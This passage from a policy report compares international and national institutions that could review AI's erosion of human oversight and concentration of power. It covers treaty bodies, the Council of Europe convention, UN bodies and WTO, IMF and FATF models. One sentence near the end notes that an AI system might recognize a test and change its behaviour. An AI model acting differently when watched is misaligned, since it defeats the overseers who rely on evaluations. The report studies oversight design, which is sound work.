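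Chan and colleagues argue that governments must also prepare their responses in advance, because AI progress could outpace normal policymaking. For example, a benefits agency that sets a minimum share of planted errors its caseworkers must catch would have to decide beforehand what to do if they fell short. It would also need enough trained staff to take over the system's work, and a contract that let it switch the system off. If it started hiring and renegotiating only after a failed test, it would gain very little time from testing every quarter.

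## Placing an AI review in an institution

A review of slow change from AI needs an institution to run the tests, keep the old results and demand an explanation when results get worse. Rost borrows a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens that has three conditions: somebody can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. Most existing AI schemes partly meet the first condition, and few meet the third.

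### The human rights treaty bodies

The treaty bodies can already ask about AI under existing treaties. If an AI system wrongly denies people benefits, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights can raise this under the right to social security. The Human Rights Committee can ask about AI in policing or elections under the rights to privacy and to take part in public affairs. Both committees use independent experts, public hearings and shadow reports, which most newer AI schemes lack.

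The main weakness of the UN human rights treaty committees is the wait between reviews, which may reach 14 years. They also examine only states, so companies do not have to answer to them. Two leading AI powers are each missing from one of the main covenants: the United States has not ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights. A committee could still ask every state it reviews for the results of any tests of human oversight. This would take little effort and might prompt some governments to run a test, but the reviews would be too infrequent to reveal a slow decline in oversight.

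### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for its human rights court. Its convention on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), covers both concerns better than any other treaty. Article 5 requires measures aimed at preventing anyone from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or judicial independence. Article 8 requires adequate oversight of AI systems. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to check compliance.

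The reporting duty is weaker. A party must report within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", with no fixed interval. The report describes what the party has done to apply the convention, so a party can easily list laws and programmes without reporting any results. The report goes to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. The conference can make recommendations and hold public hearings, but it adopts its rules by consensus, so one reluctant government could block a demanding report format.

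The convention also leaves out much of what a review of concentrated power would examine. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each party decides how to deal with private companies. According to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Overheid.nl, a Dutch government database, Norway and the EU have said they will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A federal state may also limit its duties in areas that its constituent states control. If the United States ratified on those terms, the convention might not cover a state agency like Michigan's.

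None of this is in force yet. By the Council of Europe's count, the convention had 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026. They include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The database lists only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027, and the first reports would be due by April 2029.

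This delay gives designers a chance to influence the format of the reports, which nobody has settled yet. A new committee on digital technologies looks after the convention until the conference exists. It first met in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026). A government that wants the reports to include results, such as the share of planted errors that officials catch, should propose that now.

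### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments on AI governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with at most two from any country. Each year the panel produces shorter briefs and one summary report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

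The panel assesses existing research and receives no reports from states, so it can notice a change only if someone else has measured it. Others have often measured concentration of power. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. It warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". The panel has much less data on human oversight, since it found that existing governance tools rarely include a measure of whether they work.

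The annual meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lasts up to two days. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for five minutes, the speeches alone would take 16 hours. The co-chairs write a summary, and no government has to answer questions about its record. The first dialogue was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Both bodies exclude military AI. They depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and the General Assembly encouraged companies to contribute too, on condition that the amounts are public. An AI review should refuse such money from any company it might examine. The assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate during the session that begins in September 2027, so a review should not rely on the panel to keep records for decades.

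### UNESCO, the OECD and the EU AI Act

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and asks its member states to report on it every four years. It also helps governments assess how ready their laws, institutions and infrastructure are for AI. These assessments depend on the government's cooperation and mostly describe conditions at one moment. They might show that a country has no law on human oversight, but not that its officials are checking AI less carefully each year.

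The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI. It began in 2025 and grew out of a code of conduct agreed by the G7 governments. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary and the OECD does not verify the answers, but the standard questions make companies easier to compare than their own safety reports do.

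The EU AI Act is the only one of these schemes that puts enforceable duties directly on companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, so it could obtain evidence that the other institutions could only request. However, the Act is designed to find dangerous models and products. It would not prohibit a safe model that made thousands of officials redundant, and a company's growing market share is a matter for competition law.

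| Scheme | Who reports, and how often | Who checks | Concentration of power | Weaker oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty bodies | States, in theory every two to five years | Independent experts | Only through its effects on rights | If a committee asks |
| Council of Europe convention | States, within two years and then periodically; not in force | Government representatives | Partly, but not in defence or security | Laws, unless the format requires results |
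| UN panel | Nobody; the panel publishes once a year | Scientists, using existing research | Yes, where data exist | Only if others measure it |
| UNESCO | States, every four years | UNESCO, with the government's help | Unlikely | Laws and institutions |
| OECD framework | Companies, voluntarily | Nobody verifies the answers | Unlikely | Only what a company describes |
| EU AI Act | Companies, continuously and after serious incidents | Commission and national authorities | Unlikely | Partly, once the postponed duties apply |

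In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every national body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on what it finds.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, a non-governmental group in South Africa, already publishes a regular worldwide comparison, with money mainly from Canadian and British public bodies. The second edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), assesses 135 countries. A researcher for each country answered up to 382 questions, and together they collected 68,138 data points.

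*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the index's 38 indicators. Seventeen cover government policy on subjects such as human oversight, public procurement and access to redress. Five cover civil society, and fifteen use data from other organizations to describe wider conditions, such as the rule of law. The last one records whether the government uses AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass surveillance, and a bad result lowers the country's final score.

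Researchers relied on publicly available evidence. For each policy, they recorded whether it was binding, which body was responsible for it, and whether it had a budget and any monitoring. They then looked separately for signs that the government had carried it out. Where a country had no formal policy, a government programme could still earn some credit. The results show how the numbers shrink between a promise and its execution:

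| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Some government commitment to responsible AI | 126 of 135 countries |
| A national AI policy or equivalent | 73 countries |
| Evidence that existing policies are being carried out | 55% of cases |
| A working way for civil society to take part in AI policy | 36 countries |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 countries |
| A requirement to disclose the government's own AI systems | 18% of countries |

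The average score was about 35 out of 100, with 55 in richer countries and 27 in developing ones. Researchers found credible evidence of unacceptable government uses of AI in 35 countries.

In OHCHR's terms, the index consists mainly of structural and process indicators. A country with a binding rule, a responsible office and a training programme can do well on human oversight even if its caseworkers miss most of the AI's mistakes. Some of the wider conditions are outcomes, such as the gap between men's and women's use of mobile internet, but they do not measure the effects of AI. The indicator on unacceptable uses comes closest to measuring those effects, but it depends on someone exposing the uses. Adams and colleagues concede that a government responsible for serious abuses may still score fairly well.

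One law can also greatly change the results. In a foreword to the index, the foundation president Vilas Dhar writes that the EU AI Act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition in 2024. After the researchers stopped collecting data in September 2025, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, so part of that gain has not yet taken effect.

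The index would be a poor detector of either concern in this report. It doesn't assess companies, and none of its indicators measures how power is distributed. It is also slow. The next edition will cover October 2025 to September 2027, and if it takes as long to publish as this one did, a change from the start of that period will not appear until 2028. But the index already has a network of trained researchers who can read the laws of 135 countries in the original languages, and a new review would have to find and train its own. Adding a few tests of actual oversight to that network's work would be easier than building another network.

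### Lessons from trade, finance and money laundering

Older reviews in economic policy have features that the AI schemes lack. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reviews its members' trade policies. Since 2019 it has reviewed the four largest traders every three years, the next sixteen every five years and most others every seven. The government under review and the WTO's secretariat each write a report, and other members then ask questions. The findings cannot be the basis for a legal dispute, which makes it easier for governments to be frank.

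An AI review could rank countries by their share of computing power and examine those at the top more often. Frequent reviews of just the United States and China would cover nine-tenths of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, according to estimates the UN panel cites. The same could apply to companies, with the biggest owners and users of chips answering questions every year and smaller ones less often. This ranking suits tracking concentration of power, but not human oversight. A small country that let AI decide every benefit claim would own almost no computing power, yet its citizens would need the review more than most. Countries should therefore also be reviewed more often if their agencies rely heavily on AI.

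The International Monetary Fund (IMF) normally consults each member country every year. Its staff visit the country, collect data, meet officials and write a report, which the fund's executive board discusses. Governments cannot fall behind on these reports because they do not have to write them. For AI, a permanent staff could visit the few leading developers each year and track the same figures, which they would need a legal right to obtain. The visits might change little in powerful countries, though, because rich governments that do not need an IMF loan have less reason to follow the fund's advice and can ignore it.

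The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, attaches consequences to bad findings. Experts from other countries and organizations judge a country's laws and, separately, whether those laws work in practice, so a country with the right laws can still get a poor rating. The current round of evaluations began in 2024, and the FATF aims to complete it in about six years. It updates its public lists of countries with serious weaknesses three times a year. It can't fine anyone, but foreign banks examine transactions with listed countries more closely, which gives those governments a financial reason to improve.

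In an AI version, governments could agree to sign no new contracts with a supplier that had left a serious finding unresolved for a year. This would affect companies even if their home country boycotted the review, because they sell abroad. But the threat would weaken as power became more concentrated, because a government can't drop a supplier if its tax office runs entirely on that company's models. The agreement would therefore work best if governments made it early.

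### Political objections

Governments that lead in AI are unlikely to accept foreign inspection. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose arguments Schwab and colleagues summarize, argues that the US government treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative and that international instruments can't bind it. He thinks other countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. This is a serious objection to a review of concentrated power, which has to examine American companies, but a much weaker one to a review of human oversight. Brazil, for example, could test the staff of its own benefits offices without US permission, whoever built the model they use.

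Secrecy is a harder problem. Both the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's bodies leave out military AI, and the convention also lets governments keep national security activities out of the review. A government using AI to end its dependence on the cooperation of soldiers and police would be doing so in these excluded areas. Checks by a legislative committee would provide some protection where the legislature is still independent, but almost none elsewhere.

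Better access to AI models may not solve the problem either. Rost hypothesizes that disclosure works for simple systems, such as the COMPAS sentencing tool, but loses its value when a system can recognize a test and change its behaviour. This possibility is a reason for a review to test the people who oversee AI, because such tests work even if nobody can fully explain the model.

These tests should take a manageable amount of staff time. If testers need an hour to prepare each of 400 files and caseworkers spend ten minutes on each, one office would need about 470 hours of work a year, or roughly a quarter of one employee's time. A country that tested a random sample of 50 offices would need the equivalent of 13 or 14 full-time staff, and fewer if it reused some files. Inspecting companies would take much more work per visit, but there are few leading developers.

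Another objection is that a review without the United States and China would be pointless. According to a Chatham House analysis cited by Schwab and colleagues, meaningful global coordination is blocked while private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry prevents binding commitments, and institutions can't enforce anything. The analysis predicts that coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only by building on existing institutions, but gradual change may never produce such a crisis.

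Small groups of countries can begin AI reviews on their own. Schwab and colleagues think that countries without a leading developer can build practical systems to support international agreements, even if they can't write treaties that restrain the leading laboratories. People disagree about whether these countries' rules would influence companies elsewhere. Some think a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Others think signatories to the EU's code of practice will find it cheaper to follow its safety measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself. Tests of how officials use AI can go ahead either way, since they need only the cooperation of the agencies involved.

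The most troubling objection is that a review could make things worse by approving what it fails to detect. In 2011 the IMF's own evaluation office found that the fund had given few clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, despite its regular consultations with the countries where the crisis began. Dhar sees a similar danger in AI policy, writing that "recognition begins to stand in for remedy" when nearly every government can point to a commitment.

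Reviewers can reduce this danger by stating how large a decline they could have missed. "We found no decline in oversight" sounds as though nothing is wrong. A more honest statement would be "We found no decline, but our tests would probably have missed a fall of less than eight points, and we did not examine the police." Reviewers should also refuse to give any country or company an overall pass. Governments and companies will still quote the most flattering sentence, but journalists and opposition politicians could respond by quoting the limits stated in the review.

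### Which institution to choose

No existing institution can carry out the whole review, and a new global one would probably take too long to create. The two concerns, weakening human oversight and concentrated power over AI, also need different kinds of access. National bodies can enter the thousands of offices where oversight weakens, but none can examine most of the few companies and governments that hold the power.

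National audit offices are the best place to start for human oversight. Many already have the right to inspect public agencies, and they usually report to a legislature. A group of perhaps ten countries could agree, without a treaty, on common types of planted errors and scoring rules, and run the first tests in 2027. They could also exchange staff so that each office has a foreign observer. Starting soon matters more than including every country, because the first tests would set the baseline.

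For concentration of power, the most practical option is a small permanent staff that works for several governments and visits the leading companies every year, as the IMF visits countries. The EU would have to be among those governments, because the Commission can compel companies to provide information about their models. Its legal powers don't cover everything the staff would want to see, such as military contracts or private agreements between companies outside Europe, so the staff would have to rely on public records and the companies' customers for the rest.

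If the Council of Europe's convention enters into force, its conference could hold the public hearings. Government representatives should not judge one another's records alone, and the convention lets the conference propose how to bring in outside expertise. A committee of independent experts could question each government and draft the findings, much as a treaty body does. The UN panel could then include the published results in its annual report, which reaches countries outside the convention.

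Because the public hearings would be the slowest part of this arrangement, auditors should publish their results every year and report any serious fall directly to the national legislature. The international hearing would serve as a later check on whether the government responded.
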